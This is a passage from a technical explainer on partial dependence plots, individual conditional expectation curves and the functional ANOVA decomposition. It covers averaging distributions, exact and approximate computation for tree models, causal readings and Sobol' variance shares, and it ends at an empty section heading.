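# Partial dependence plots and the functional ANOVA decomposition

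## Models, inputs and the distributions used for averaging

A partial dependence plot shows how a fitted model's average prediction changes as one or two of its inputs change. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition writes the same model as the sum of a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all the inputs together. The decomposition goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot.

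When the inputs are independent, the partial dependence curve of one input equals the constant term of the functional ANOVA decomposition plus that input's own function in the decomposition. Real inputs are rarely independent, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from having to choose which distribution to average over.

A fitted model is a prediction rule estimated from data. Mathematically, it is a function f that takes the values of d inputs, x1 to xd, and returns one number, such as a house price or the probability that a borrower defaults. The task here is to describe f, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written formula, and however accurate it is.

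One can draw f as a curve if it has one input, and as a contour map or heatmap if it has two. With ten inputs there is no such picture. One could fix eight inputs and map the other two, but using ten values for each fixed input would produce 100 million maps for each of the 45 possible pairs. Friedman concluded that the useful plots cover one or two inputs at a time, and warned that a collection of them will seldom show all of f. They help most when f consists mainly of effects of single inputs and small groups.

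### Additive functions and interactions

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, define f as additive in an input if f equals a function of that input alone plus a function that does not depend on it. If this holds for every input, f is an additive function, and d curves, one per input, and a constant describe it completely. A simple example is x1 + x2, where raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output whatever the value of x2.

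The product x1·x2 behaves differently. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 now adds x2, so the same step is worth 5 when x2 is 5 and −3 when x2 is −3. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. A quick test compares the outputs at the four corners of a square:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For an additive function, the alternating sum of the values at the four corners of a square is 0 because the terms cancel. For x1·x2 on the unit square the sum is 1, so x1·x2 cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2. A nonzero sum on one square proves an interaction, but ruling one out requires the sum to be 0 on every square.

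### Why a split into effects needs a rule

A function with interactions needs extra terms. For two inputs the general form is

f(x1, x2) = c + a1(x1) + a2(x2) + a12(x1, x2)

where c is a constant, a1 and a2 are the main effects and a12 is the pair interaction. With d inputs there are 2^d terms, or 1,024 for ten inputs. A split of this kind always exists, since one can put all of f into the last term and set the others to zero. That also shows the problem: the form alone does not determine the terms.

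The function x1·x2 can be described as a pure interaction with no main effects, or written as 3x1 + x1·(x2 − 3), which moves 3x1 out of the interaction and into the main effect of x1. Both versions give the same prediction for every input. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) treat the general case, a linear model with a product term, and show that its main effects can disappear altogether. For instance, x1 + x2 + x1·x2, which is written as two main effects and an interaction, equals (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 1, a single product and a constant.

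Their other example has two inputs that each take the value 0 or 1. The function AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 when at least one of them is. These look like two different kinds of interaction. Now let s be −1 when the inputs agree and +1 when they differ. Then

AND = 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5·(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25·s

OR = 0.75 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5·(x2 − 0.5) + 0.25·s

AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions follow the same pattern. Lengerich and colleagues slightly overstate this by calling the interactions identical, since their own formulas give them opposite signs. Still, a reader who compared raw interaction tables would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how AND and OR differ.

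Some properties of f do not depend on how it is written as a sum of terms. Gevaert and Saeys consider x1 + x2·x3, which can also be written as 2x1 plus a three-input term, x2·x3 − x1. The three-input term is an artefact of the rewriting. They prove that every function can be written as a sum of terms over a unique smallest collection of input groups, which for this function are x1 alone and x2 with x3. Which inputs interact is therefore a property of f, while how much of f to credit to each main effect is a matter of convention. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) similarly say in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that discussing the terms means little before one has agreed on a rule for identifying them.

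A natural rule is to leave in the interaction only what the main effects cannot carry. For the product this leads to

x1·x2 = −αβ + β·x1 + α·x2 + (x1 − α)·(x2 − β)

which is true for any numbers α and β. The obvious choice is the average of x1 for α and the average of x2 for β, so that the interaction term averages to zero over either input. But then the main effect of x1 has slope β. In a population where x2 averages 3, x1 has a main effect of slope 3, and in a population where x2 averages 0 it has none, although f is the same function in both. The effects of a model therefore depend on a distribution as well as on f.

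### Joint, marginal, product and conditional distributions

Suppose the inputs include height and weight, and everyone in the population is either short (160 cm) or tall (180 cm) and either light (60 kg) or heavy (80 kg). The joint distribution, P, gives the share of people with each combination.

| Combination | Share under P | Share under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Short and light | 40% | 25% |
| Short and heavy | 10% | 25% |
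| Tall and light | 10% | 25% |
| Tall and heavy | 40% | 25% |

The marginal distribution of height, which ignores weight, is half short and half tall. The marginal distribution of weight is half light and half heavy. Multiplying the two gives the product of the marginals, Q, in which each of the four combinations has a share of one quarter. Q keeps the distribution of each input but removes all dependence between them. With a real dataset, one can approximate Q by shuffling each column separately, so that a tall person's height may end up next to a light person's weight.

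The conditional distribution of one input is its distribution among the cases where another input has a given value. Among tall people, 80% are heavy, compared with 50% of the whole population. Height and weight would be independent if knowing one did not change the distribution of the other, or equivalently if P equaled Q, but here they are dependent. For continuous inputs, the same definitions apply with densities in place of shares.

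### Three ways of averaging out the other inputs

The usual way to reduce a function f of many inputs to a function of one is to fix that input and average f over the others. This average can be defined in at least three ways, and the literature is not always clear about which one is meant.

We now add a third input, age, to the example, with half the population younger and half older. Height is x1 (−1 for short, +1 for tall), weight is x2 (−1 for light, +1 for heavy), and age is x3 (0 for younger, 1 for older). The model is f = x1·x2 + x3. We want a curve for age, so we average out height and weight.

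- The first option is to average over the joint distribution of height and weight in the whole population. The product x1·x2 is +1 for the 80% whose height and weight match and −1 for the other 20%, so it averages 0.6. The curve is 0.6 for the younger group and 1.6 for the older.
- Averaging over Q treats height and weight as unrelated. The product then averages 0, and the curve goes from 0 to 1.
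- The third option averages over height and weight given the age in question. Suppose that they match for 90% of younger people and 70% of older people. The product averages 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, and the curve goes from 0.8 to 1.4.

Making someone older while keeping height and weight the same raises f by exactly 1. The first two curves also rise by 1 and differ only in level. The third rises by 0.6 because it also reflects the weaker link between height and weight among older people in this population.

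Gevaert and Saeys explain the difference between the first two options in terms of sampling. The first option copies all the averaged-out inputs from a single drawn row of the data, while Q draws each of these inputs separately. The two options coincide if only one input is averaged out, or if the averaged-out inputs do not interact with each other in f. Otherwise even the shape of the curve can change. If the model were x1·x2·x3, the first option would give 0.6·x3 and averaging over Q would give a flat line at zero.

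The difference between the first and third options usually matters more in practice. Friedman chose the first for partial dependence because conditional averaging mixes the model's dependence on an input with associations among the inputs. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this happens even though the inputs concerned do not interact. Its model includes the terms x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is −1 or +1 with equal probability and x4 scatters around x3. Averaging over the other inputs' own distribution gives 2·x4 as the effect of x4. Conditional averaging gives 2·x4 plus the expected value of x3 at that x4, which comes from the model's x3 term.

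Conditional averaging has the advantage of evaluating f only at combinations of inputs that occur in the population, while the other two options can pair a fixed value with values that never accompany it in real data. When the inputs are independent, all three options give the same results because they use the same distribution for the other inputs. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that the first and third options, which they call marginal and conditional, agree in this case. They also consider replacing the other inputs with a single reference point, which involves no averaging.

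### Expectation, variance and orthogonality

The expectation of a quantity, written E, is its probability-weighted average. The variance measures the quantity's spread and is the expected squared distance from that average. Both depend on the distribution, so a subscript shows which one is used where it matters, with E_P for an average under P and E_Q for an average under Q.

Two functions a and b of the inputs are orthogonal under a distribution if their product averages to zero, E[a·b] = 0. With the coding above, height and weight are orthogonal under Q, where x1·x2 averages 0, but not under P, where it averages 0.6. For functions that each average zero, as height and weight do here, orthogonal means the same as uncorrelated.

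Orthogonality matters because it lets variances add. Coded height and coded weight each have variance 1. Under Q their sum has variance 2, with 1 from each input. Under P the sum has variance 3.2, and the additional 1.2 comes from the covariance between height and weight, so it can't be attributed to either input alone.

Orthogonality is weaker than independence, so the lecture slides *Additive Decomposition* are mistaken when they describe orthogonal components as "mutually independent". For example, suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then x and x² − 2/3 are orthogonal, because each has mean zero and so does their product, but they are not independent, because x determines x² − 2/3.

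### Notation

The letter u stands for a set of inputs, such as {1} or {1, 2}, and the complement of u is the set of all other inputs. Four families of functions each have one member for every u.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PD_u | Partial dependence function: the average of f with the inputs in u at chosen values and the complement following its own joint distribution. For the empty set it is the average prediction. |
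| g_u | Component of the general-marginal ANOVA, which is the functional ANOVA decomposition of f under Q, with any marginal distributions. |
| m_u | Partial dependence component: what remains of PD_u after subtracting the components of all smaller sets inside u (inclusion–exclusion). These components always add up to f. |
| h_u | Component of the generalised functional ANOVA, a decomposition for dependent inputs. |

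The components h_u are defined by hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be uncorrelated under P with every function of a smaller subset of its inputs. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that this condition is weaker than full orthogonality. For example, the main effects of two different inputs may still be correlated. When the inputs are independent, g_u, m_u and h_u are the same function.

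Published names for these objects are inconsistent. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) introduces "partial dependence decomposition" as a name for the ANOVA with general marginal distributions, which corresponds to g_u. Gevaert and Saeys use the same name for m_u, the version that averages over the joint distribution of the removed inputs, and distinguish it from the version based on Q.

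## What a partial dependence function computes

A partial dependence function gives the average prediction that a model would make if one or two inputs had the same chosen values in every case. Write v for the chosen values of the inputs in u, and W for the values of the complement in a random case from the population. Friedman defines the function as

PD_u(v) = E_P[f(v, W)]

For one input, this is PD_1(v) = E_P[f(v, X2, …, Xd)], and for two inputs, it is PD_12(v1, v2) = E_P[f(v1, v2, X3, …, Xd)]. If u contains every input, no inputs remain to average over, so PD_u is f itself.

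The population is usually out of reach, so n rows of data stand in for it:

PD_u(v) ≈ [f(v, w_1) + f(v, w_2) + … + f(v, w_n)] / n

Here w_i contains the complement's values in row i. To compute one point of a curve, we set the chosen input to v in every row, leave the other inputs unchanged, and average the model's n predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values gives the whole curve. A plot for two inputs needs a two-dimensional grid, so 20 values per input require 400 averages.

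Each row contributes all of its other inputs together, so W keeps the joint distribution of the complement, as in the first age curve of the previous section. Overwriting removes only the dependence between the complement and the inputs in u. Many papers, including *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), call the distribution of W "marginal". The term is correct because the distribution does not condition on the inputs in u, but the inputs within W can still depend on each other.

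### An example with four rows

Take f = x1·x2 and a dataset with the rows (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). To get the curve for x1, we set x1 to each of its four values in every row. The table shows the 16 predictions, with those for observed rows in bold.

| x1 set to | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
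| 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **9** | 4.5 |

Each average is v·(0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4, so the curve is 1.5·x1. Four of the 16 evaluations fall on observed rows. The other 12 use unobserved combinations, such as x1 = 3 with x2 = 0, and may distort the curve, depending on how f behaves where there are no data. The curve can also differ from the predictions for real cases. At x1 = 3 it equals 4.5, but the prediction for the only row with x1 = 3 is 9.

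### What the average recovers exactly

In the four-row example, the curve has the right shape because f is proportional to x1 for every value of x2. Friedman identified two kinds of model for which the curve always has the right shape.

Suppose that the inputs in u contribute a separate term, so that f(v, w) = a(v) + b(w). Then

PD_u(v) = E_P[a(v) + b(W)] = a(v) + E_P[b(W)]

The last term is a single number, the same for every v, so the curve is a(v) moved up or down by a constant. Now suppose that the inputs in u contribute a separate factor, so that f(v, w) = a(v)·b(w). Then

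PD_u(v) = E_P[a(v)·b(W)] = a(v)·E_P[b(W)]

and the curve is a(v) times a constant. In the four-row example, a(v) is v and the constant is 1.5, the mean of x2.

Neither proof assumes that the inputs are independent. Inside the expectation v is fixed, so only the distribution of W matters, not how W relates to the inputs in u. Conditional averaging lacks this property because the average of b(W) would then change with v. In the four-row data, the conditional mean curve for x1 is x1², not a straight line.

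The result for factors has an exception that Friedman does not mention. The curve is flat if b(W) averages zero, whatever the shape of a(v), and upside down if the average is negative. Replacing x2 with x2 − 1.5 in the four-row example gives a flat line at zero, although x1 still affects the prediction in every row.

In one application, Friedman predicted income from 13 other answers in 9,409 questionnaires filled out by shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Allowing interactions barely reduced the error, so Friedman plotted an additive model. In such a model, the one-input curves completely describe each input's contribution. The curve for age peaks at 45 to 54.

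### When the average hides the effect

For other models, Friedman considers the average a useful summary if the shape of f as a function of v does not depend too strongly on the values of the complement. One way to check this is to plot f(v, w_i) for each of a few randomly chosen rows and compare these curves with their average.

Goldstein and colleagues developed this check into the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has one curve for every row. Each curve shows how the prediction for that row would change if the chosen input changed and the other inputs stayed the same. An ICE curve involves no averaging, despite the word "expectation" in its name. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the four-row example, the ICE curves for x1 are 0, x1, 2·x1 and 3·x1, and their average is 1.5·x1.

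ICE curves reveal interactions. If f(v, w) = a(v) + b(w), the curves for rows i and j differ by b(w_i) − b(w_j), which does not depend on v, so all the curves are parallel. If the curves are not parallel, the chosen input must interact with something in the complement. The partial dependence curve alone cannot show whether there is an interaction, because it is a single curve in either case.

Goldstein and colleagues give a simulated example in which the average is badly misleading. The outcome is

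Y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x3 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope for x2 is thus +5 in half of the cases and −5 in the other half. They drew 1,000 cases, with the three inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and fitted a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve for x2 is close to flat, while the ICE plot shows some lines rising steeply and others falling steeply. Correlation can't be the cause here, since the inputs are independent. The flat curve is correct as an average, and the error would lie in concluding that the model ignores x2.

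The same thing can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to house prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes is nearly flat, falling slightly at most. To make the individual curves easier to compare, they shifted each one to start at zero, which produces a *centred* ICE plot. This plot shows that the predicted price rises with age in some districts and falls in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of observed prices. The number of rooms may explain this, since predictions tend to rise with age where homes have more rooms than the median and fall where they have fewer. Plotting the slopes of the curves shows that the interaction appears mainly above an age of about 60.

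A partial dependence plot for two inputs can also show an interaction, if those two inputs are the ones that interact. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets and plotted the pairs formed by the three most influential inputs. In the plot of gallium and zirconium, zirconium has little effect on the prediction when gallium is at its lowest levels, and vice versa. The effect of each grows as the other increases.

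### Computing the curve

Applying the sample formula directly is known as brute force. It takes k·n predictions for a curve with k grid values, and k·d·n for the curves of all d inputs. If the model consists of T decision trees of depth D, computing all d curves takes O(k·d·n·T·D) steps, according to *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026). The O means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. Plots for all pairs of inputs take O(k²·d²·n·T·D) steps. One of the paper's test datasets has 472,432 rows and 397 inputs, so even five grid values per input require about 940 million predictions.

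Friedman's original paper describes a shortcut for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single inputs, such as whether a person is tall, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. To find the partial dependence at v, one starts at the top with a weight of 1. At a test of an input in u, one follows the branch that fits v. At a test of an input in the complement, one follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the share of training cases at that point that took it. The partial dependence is the weighted average of the predictions in the leaves reached. This weighted traversal uses only the case counts stored with the tree, so it requires no further pass through the training data.

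When inputs are dependent, however, the traversal can give the wrong answer. Take the population from the previous section, in which half of the people are heavy but 80% of the tall people are. A model predicts 1 for anyone who is both tall and heavy and 0 for everyone else. The partial dependence at "tall" is 0.5, since half of the population would be tall and heavy if everyone were tall. Two trees can represent this model:

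- If the tree asks about height first, the traversal follows the "tall" branch. It then weights the question about weight by the shares among tall people, and the result is 0.8.
- If the tree asks about weight first, the traversal gives the "heavy" branch a weight of 0.5 and then follows "tall" within it. The result is 0.5, which is correct.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) point out this flaw in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. They prove that TreeSHAP, a popular method that uses the same approximation to attribute predictions to inputs, can give different results for two trees with identical predictions, and that the error can persist however large the dataset is.

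This matters in practice because the traversal is often the default. According to the scikit-learn user guide page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, this widely used Python library offers a "brute" method and a "recursion" method, and it defaults to recursion, which is Friedman's traversal, for the tree models that support it. The guide warns that the two methods will probably disagree when inputs are correlated, because they treat unlikely combinations of inputs differently.

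The blog post *Partial Dependence Trees* shows the disagreement with a small tree that predicts survival on the Titanic. Brute force gives 0.169 for adult men and 0.707 for everyone else, while recursion gives 0.164 and 0.718. The post concludes that recursion computes the conditional average. This is true for this input, as it was for the tree that split on height first, but not in general. In the post's own results, the two methods agree exactly on the effect of travelling first class.

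The differences can be much larger than in the Titanic example. Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark datasets and compared the average absolute size of the leading partial dependence components. The traversal's figures differed from the exact ones by more than 30% in 33 of the datasets. Exact averaging over a sample of 100 rows differed by that much in 9 datasets, and over 50 rows in 18, so a small sample was safer than the traversal. In census data on income, the exact interaction between age and family role is slightly positive for husbands of prime working age and close to zero or slightly negative for wives, but the traversal gives zero for both.

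Liu and colleagues also offer an exact alternative called FastPD. Each leaf of a tree sets limits on some of the inputs, and the partial dependence at v is a sum over the leaves whose limits v satisfies:

PD_u(v) = sum of (leaf's prediction) × (share of rows whose other inputs satisfy the leaf's limits)

In the example, the leaf for tall and heavy people predicts 1, and half of all rows satisfy its limit on weight, so the answer is 0.5 for either tree. FastPD computes these shares of rows in advance and reuses them for every point, so its running time grows with the number of data rows plus the number of points. The running time of brute force grows with the product of the two.

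Wettenstein and colleagues published a faster exact algorithm, Woodelf++, in May 2026. It gives each input a switch, which is on if the input has the plotted value and off if it has its value from a data row. The algorithm rewrites the average prediction as a weighted sum of logical conditions on these switches. Turning one switch on and leaving the others off gives the partial dependence of that input. With L leaves per tree, the cost for the curves of all inputs is

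O(n·T·L + k·T·L·D + T·L·2^D·D)

The number of rows n and the number of grid values k now appear in separate terms, so a finer grid adds little computation. Computation grows exponentially with the depth D, but at a depth of 6 the factor 2^D is only 64.

The table gives the running times that Wettenstein and colleagues report for models with 100 trees of depth up to 6, without a graphics processor. The fraud dataset has 472,432 rows, and the network-intrusion dataset has 4.9 million rows and 127 inputs.

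| Task | scikit-learn, brute force | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud data, all inputs, 5 values each | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Fraud data, all inputs, 100 values each | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Fraud data, all pairs, 5 values per input | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Intrusion data, all inputs, 5 values each | 72.1 minutes | 520 seconds | 95.6 seconds |
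| Intrusion data, all pairs, 5 values per input | 9 days (estimate) | 568 seconds | 95.2 seconds |

On the one-input task with five values, scikit-learn's approximate traversal is still faster, at 3.3 seconds for the fraud data and 5.5 seconds for the intrusion data. But when the exact computation takes 15 seconds, there is little reason to accept an approximation that depends on the order of the splits in a tree.

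Fast computation also removes the need to choose a grid. A tree model's prediction changes only where an input crosses one of the model's thresholds, so evaluating the curve at those thresholds captures every step. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 thresholds are enough, whereas 100 evenly spaced values still miss some of the exact jumps. Wettenstein and colleagues describe a fraud model whose prediction spikes for people who leave their salary at a default of 60,000, which an ordinary grid could easily skip.

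### Partial dependence as a training constraint

Partial dependence can also guide a model's training. In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (July 2026), Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu train a neural network so that its partial dependence has a shape chosen in advance. The method relies on the recovery properties. If an expert knows that some inputs enter the true relationship as a separate term or factor a(v), then the true partial dependence must be a(v) multiplied by a constant, plus another constant, even if the inputs are dependent.

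Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

(1 − λ)·(prediction error) + λ·(partial dependence error)

The prediction error is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the observed outcomes. The partial dependence error is the mean squared difference between the network's partial dependence and the target curve, and λ sets the relative weight of the two errors. Usually the expert knows the form of the target, such as logarithmic, but not its constants. In that case the method first fits the target curve to the outcomes, then trains the network towards it, adjusting the constants after every 50 rounds of training to match the network's current partial dependence.

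One test used a product of a function of x1 and a function of x2, with the two inputs correlated. The constrained networks trained on 50 cases predicted about as well as an unconstrained network trained on 300, or much better if the constraint applied at evenly spaced values of x1 instead of only at observed ones. On real data about concrete strength, Claes and colleagues assumed that strength depends logarithmically on age. This assumption reduced the error with 25 or 50 training cases, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew to 100.

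The benefit was greatest outside the range of the training data. When the networks were trained only on concrete up to 15 days old, those with the constraint at evenly spaced ages predicted almost as well as if they had been trained on all ages. Applying the constraint only at observed ages helped little and sometimes did harm. The gain comes from the expert's knowledge of ages that the data do not cover, so it depends on the logarithm being roughly right at those ages. Claes and colleagues find that the method tolerates errors in the assumed shape as long as it remains a reasonable approximation.

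The constraint takes a lot of computation because every point on the curve requires an average over the data, although using a random subset of rows can reduce this. Because the constraint applies only to the average, a network could satisfy it with individual effects that are wrong but cancel out. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves as future work.

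### What the curve says about the world

A partial dependence curve describes the model f. Its definition does not involve Y, the outcome that f predicts, so different models of the same data can have different curves. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, compared three kinds of model that predict the fuel economy of 398 cars. Acceleration correlates strongly with fuel economy, but all three partial dependence curves show only a small effect, and its direction differs between models.

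Under certain conditions a partial dependence curve does describe a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie start from the observation that Friedman's definition has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

E[Y | do(x_u = v)] = E_P[ E[Y | x_u = v, W] ]

The left side is the average outcome if someone intervened to set the inputs in u to v for everyone. The inner expectation on the right is the average outcome among cases with those inputs, which most prediction models estimate. If f estimates it accurately, the right side is PD_u(v).

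The formula holds if the complement meets the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that no input in the complement be an effect of the inputs in u. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and body weight. If exercise reduces weight, the curve for exercise leaves out the benefit that comes through weight loss, because the average keeps everyone's weight as it was. The criterion also requires the complement to block every back-door path, meaning every non-causal route by which the inputs in u and the outcome could be associated. Most such routes run through a common cause, so an unmeasured common cause is enough to invalidate the causal reading.

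Every combination of inputs that enters the average must also have a chance of occurring in the population. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*, lists this overlap condition and links it to extrapolation. The four-row dataset violates it because it has no observed outcome for x1 = 3 with x2 = 0. The model still returns a prediction there, so its partial dependence is well defined even when the data cannot determine the true curve.

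Zhao also distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. A model's inputs alone determine its output, so there can be no hidden common cause of an input and the output. Changing x1 while holding the other inputs fixed changes the output exactly as f specifies. But the effect depends on which other inputs are held fixed. In Zhao's example, x1 and z are independent random signs (−1 or +1), and x2 = x1·z. A model that takes x1 and x2 and returns x2 has flat ICE curves for x1. A model that takes x1 and z and returns x1·z always makes the same prediction as the first, but its ICE curves for x1 all slope.

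Checking the back-door criterion requires knowledge that is not in the data. Zhao and Hastie use air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston as an example. They assume that pollution does not affect any of the other inputs, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that these inputs block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence curves suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause missing from the data. They recommend using such curves to form hypotheses, then testing those with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

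## The functional ANOVA decomposition with any set of marginal distributions

The analysis of variance began as a method for analysing experiments. In 1923 Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie divided the variance in a set of results among the experiment's factors, such as crop variety and fertiliser, and combinations of those factors. Each factor took a few fixed values, so the results formed a grid. In *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, Owen (2012) credits Hoeffding with extending the method from grids to functions.

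In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), Hoeffding studied U-statistics, which average a fixed function over every way of choosing a few observations from a sample. Gini's mean difference, for example, is the average gap between pairs of observations. Hoeffding showed that such averages are nearly normally distributed in large samples. The function's inputs were separate observations, so they were independent.

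Ilya Sobol′ arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration, with inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Owen calls Hoeffding's approach an analysis and Sobol′'s a synthesis. Hoeffding started from the whole function and subtracted averages, while Sobol′ wrote the function as a series of step-shaped pieces and grouped those that involve the same inputs.

### Any marginals, but independent inputs

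Few real inputs are uniformly distributed, though that assumption makes sense for an integral over a cube. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, define the decomposition for any distribution under which the inputs are independent and f² has a finite average. An input can have a skewed distribution, like income, or take unordered values, like a postcode.

The term "general marginal" means that each input can have any distribution. As *PDD-SHAP* points out, this version of the decomposition still assumes that the inputs are independent.

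The shape of the marginal distributions does not matter because we can draw any input, such as income, by drawing a percentile uniformly between 0 and 100 and looking up the value at that percentile. Doing this for every input turns a function of independent inputs into a function of independent uniform inputs, so the uniform case covers every set of marginals. However, the conversion cannot remove dependence. If tall people tend to be heavy, people with a high height percentile also tend to have a high weight percentile.

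We can still decompose a fitted model this way when its real inputs are dependent, by averaging over Q, the product of the marginals, instead of the joint distribution P.

### The recursion

Fix the inputs in u at the values v, and let W hold the values of the complement, drawn from Q. Write

A_u(v) = E_Q[f(v, W)]

for the average of f. When the inputs really are independent, this is the partial dependence function. If u is empty, A_u is the overall average of f, and if u contains every input, A_u is f itself.

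The constant is the overall average. Every other component is what remains of A_u after subtracting the components of all smaller sets:

g_∅ = E_Q[f]

g_1(v1) = A_1(v1) − g_∅

g_12(v1, v2) = A_12(v1, v2) − g_1(v1) − g_2(v2) − g_∅

g_u(v) = A_u(v) − (sum of g_s over all sets s inside u other than u itself)

Applying the last line to the set of all inputs shows that the components add up to f. Substituting the main effects into the third line gives

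g_12 = A_12 − A_1 − A_2 + g_∅

which has the same pattern of signs as the four-corner test for interactions. The test compares f with its values at a reference corner, and the pair interaction compares it with averages.

### Why every component averages to zero

If u contains input j, then averaging g_u over x_j gives zero, whatever the values of the other inputs in u. For an interaction between two yes/no inputs, each row and each column of the 2-by-2 table therefore has a weighted average of zero. The useful properties of the decomposition all follow from these zero averages.

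A main effect has this property because A_1 averages to g_∅ over x1, so the difference between them averages to zero. We prove the property for larger sets by induction, assuming that it holds for every set smaller than u. Let t be the set u without j. The components of all subsets of u, including u itself, add up to A_u by the recursion. We then average both sides of this equation over x_j.

- A_u becomes A_t. It is already an average over the complement of u, and under Q the complement does not depend on x_j. Averaging over x_j as well therefore gives the average over the complement of t. This step requires independence.
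- Among the components, those that do not involve x_j stay the same, and by the recursion they add up to A_t. The components of smaller sets that contain j average to zero by assumption. Only the average of g_u remains.

The equation now says that A_t plus the average of g_u equals A_t, so the average of g_u is zero.

**Uniqueness.** Suppose that some other functions a_u also add up to f, and that each depends only on the inputs in u and averages to zero over any one of them. Averaging f over the complement of u removes every term that involves an input outside u, so the remaining terms add up to A_u. This holds for every u, so the functions a_u satisfy the recursion and must equal g_u. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) takes the zero averages as the definition and derives the formulas from them. For example, the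 split of x1·x2 into 3x1 and x1·(x2 − 3) satisfies the definition only if x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 3.

The components g_s and g_t are orthogonal whenever s and t are different sets. The sets differ in at least one input, so say that j is in s but not in t. When we average the product g_s·g_t over x_j, g_t stays constant and g_s averages to zero, so the product averages to zero.

The same argument works if we replace g_t with any function that does not involve x_j, so a component is orthogonal to every function that leaves out at least one of the component's inputs. The constant plus the main effects is therefore the additive approximation to f with the smallest mean squared error under Q, because the rest of f consists of interactions, which are orthogonal to every additive function.

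Orthogonality applies to pairs of components. Hoyt and Owen note that the product of three components need not average to zero. For example, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. If f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, the three terms are the components, and their product is always 1.

### Splitting the variance

Squaring f − g_∅ produces the square of each component and the products of different components. The products average to zero, which leaves

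Var_Q(f) = sum of Var_Q(g_u) over all non-empty sets u

Dividing each term by Var_Q(f) gives the Sobol′ shares S_u, also called Sobol′ indices. They are never negative and they add up to 1.

Sobol′ illustrates the shares with a product of eight factors, each depending on its own uniform input and averaging 1. The first two factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. The main effects of the first two inputs each account for 32.9% of the variance, and those of the other six for 2.1% each. The interaction between the first two inputs accounts for 11.0%. There are 255 components besides the constant, but the 8 main effects and 28 pair interactions account for about 98% of the variance. Dropping the rest would give a mean squared error of about 2% of the variance, because the variances of the dropped components add up.

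The share of a main effect leaves out the input's interactions. The total share T_j includes them by adding up S_u over every set that contains j. It can be computed without finding any component:

T_j·Var_Q(f) = ½·E_Q[(f(x) − f(x′))²]

Here x′ is x with a new random value for x_j. Components that do not involve x_j cancel in the difference. The others average to zero over x_j, so the squared difference counts their variance twice on average, once for the old value and once for the new, and the factor ½ corrects for this.

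A small total share can justify fixing a group of inputs. Sobol′ proves that if the fixed values are chosen at random, then with probability above one half, the mean squared error as a fraction of the variance is less than three times the group's total share.

The total shares of all inputs add up to the *mean dimension*, which is the average number of inputs in a component, weighted by variance share, because the sum counts a pair interaction twice, a three-way interaction three times, and so on. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1. Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network computes one score per digit, and the mean dimensions of these scores ranged from 1.35 to 2.0. Interactions among large numbers of pixels therefore contribute very little. It would have been infeasible to establish this by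 computing all 2^784 components. The calculation treats pixels as independent, which is not true of real images.

### The product of two inputs

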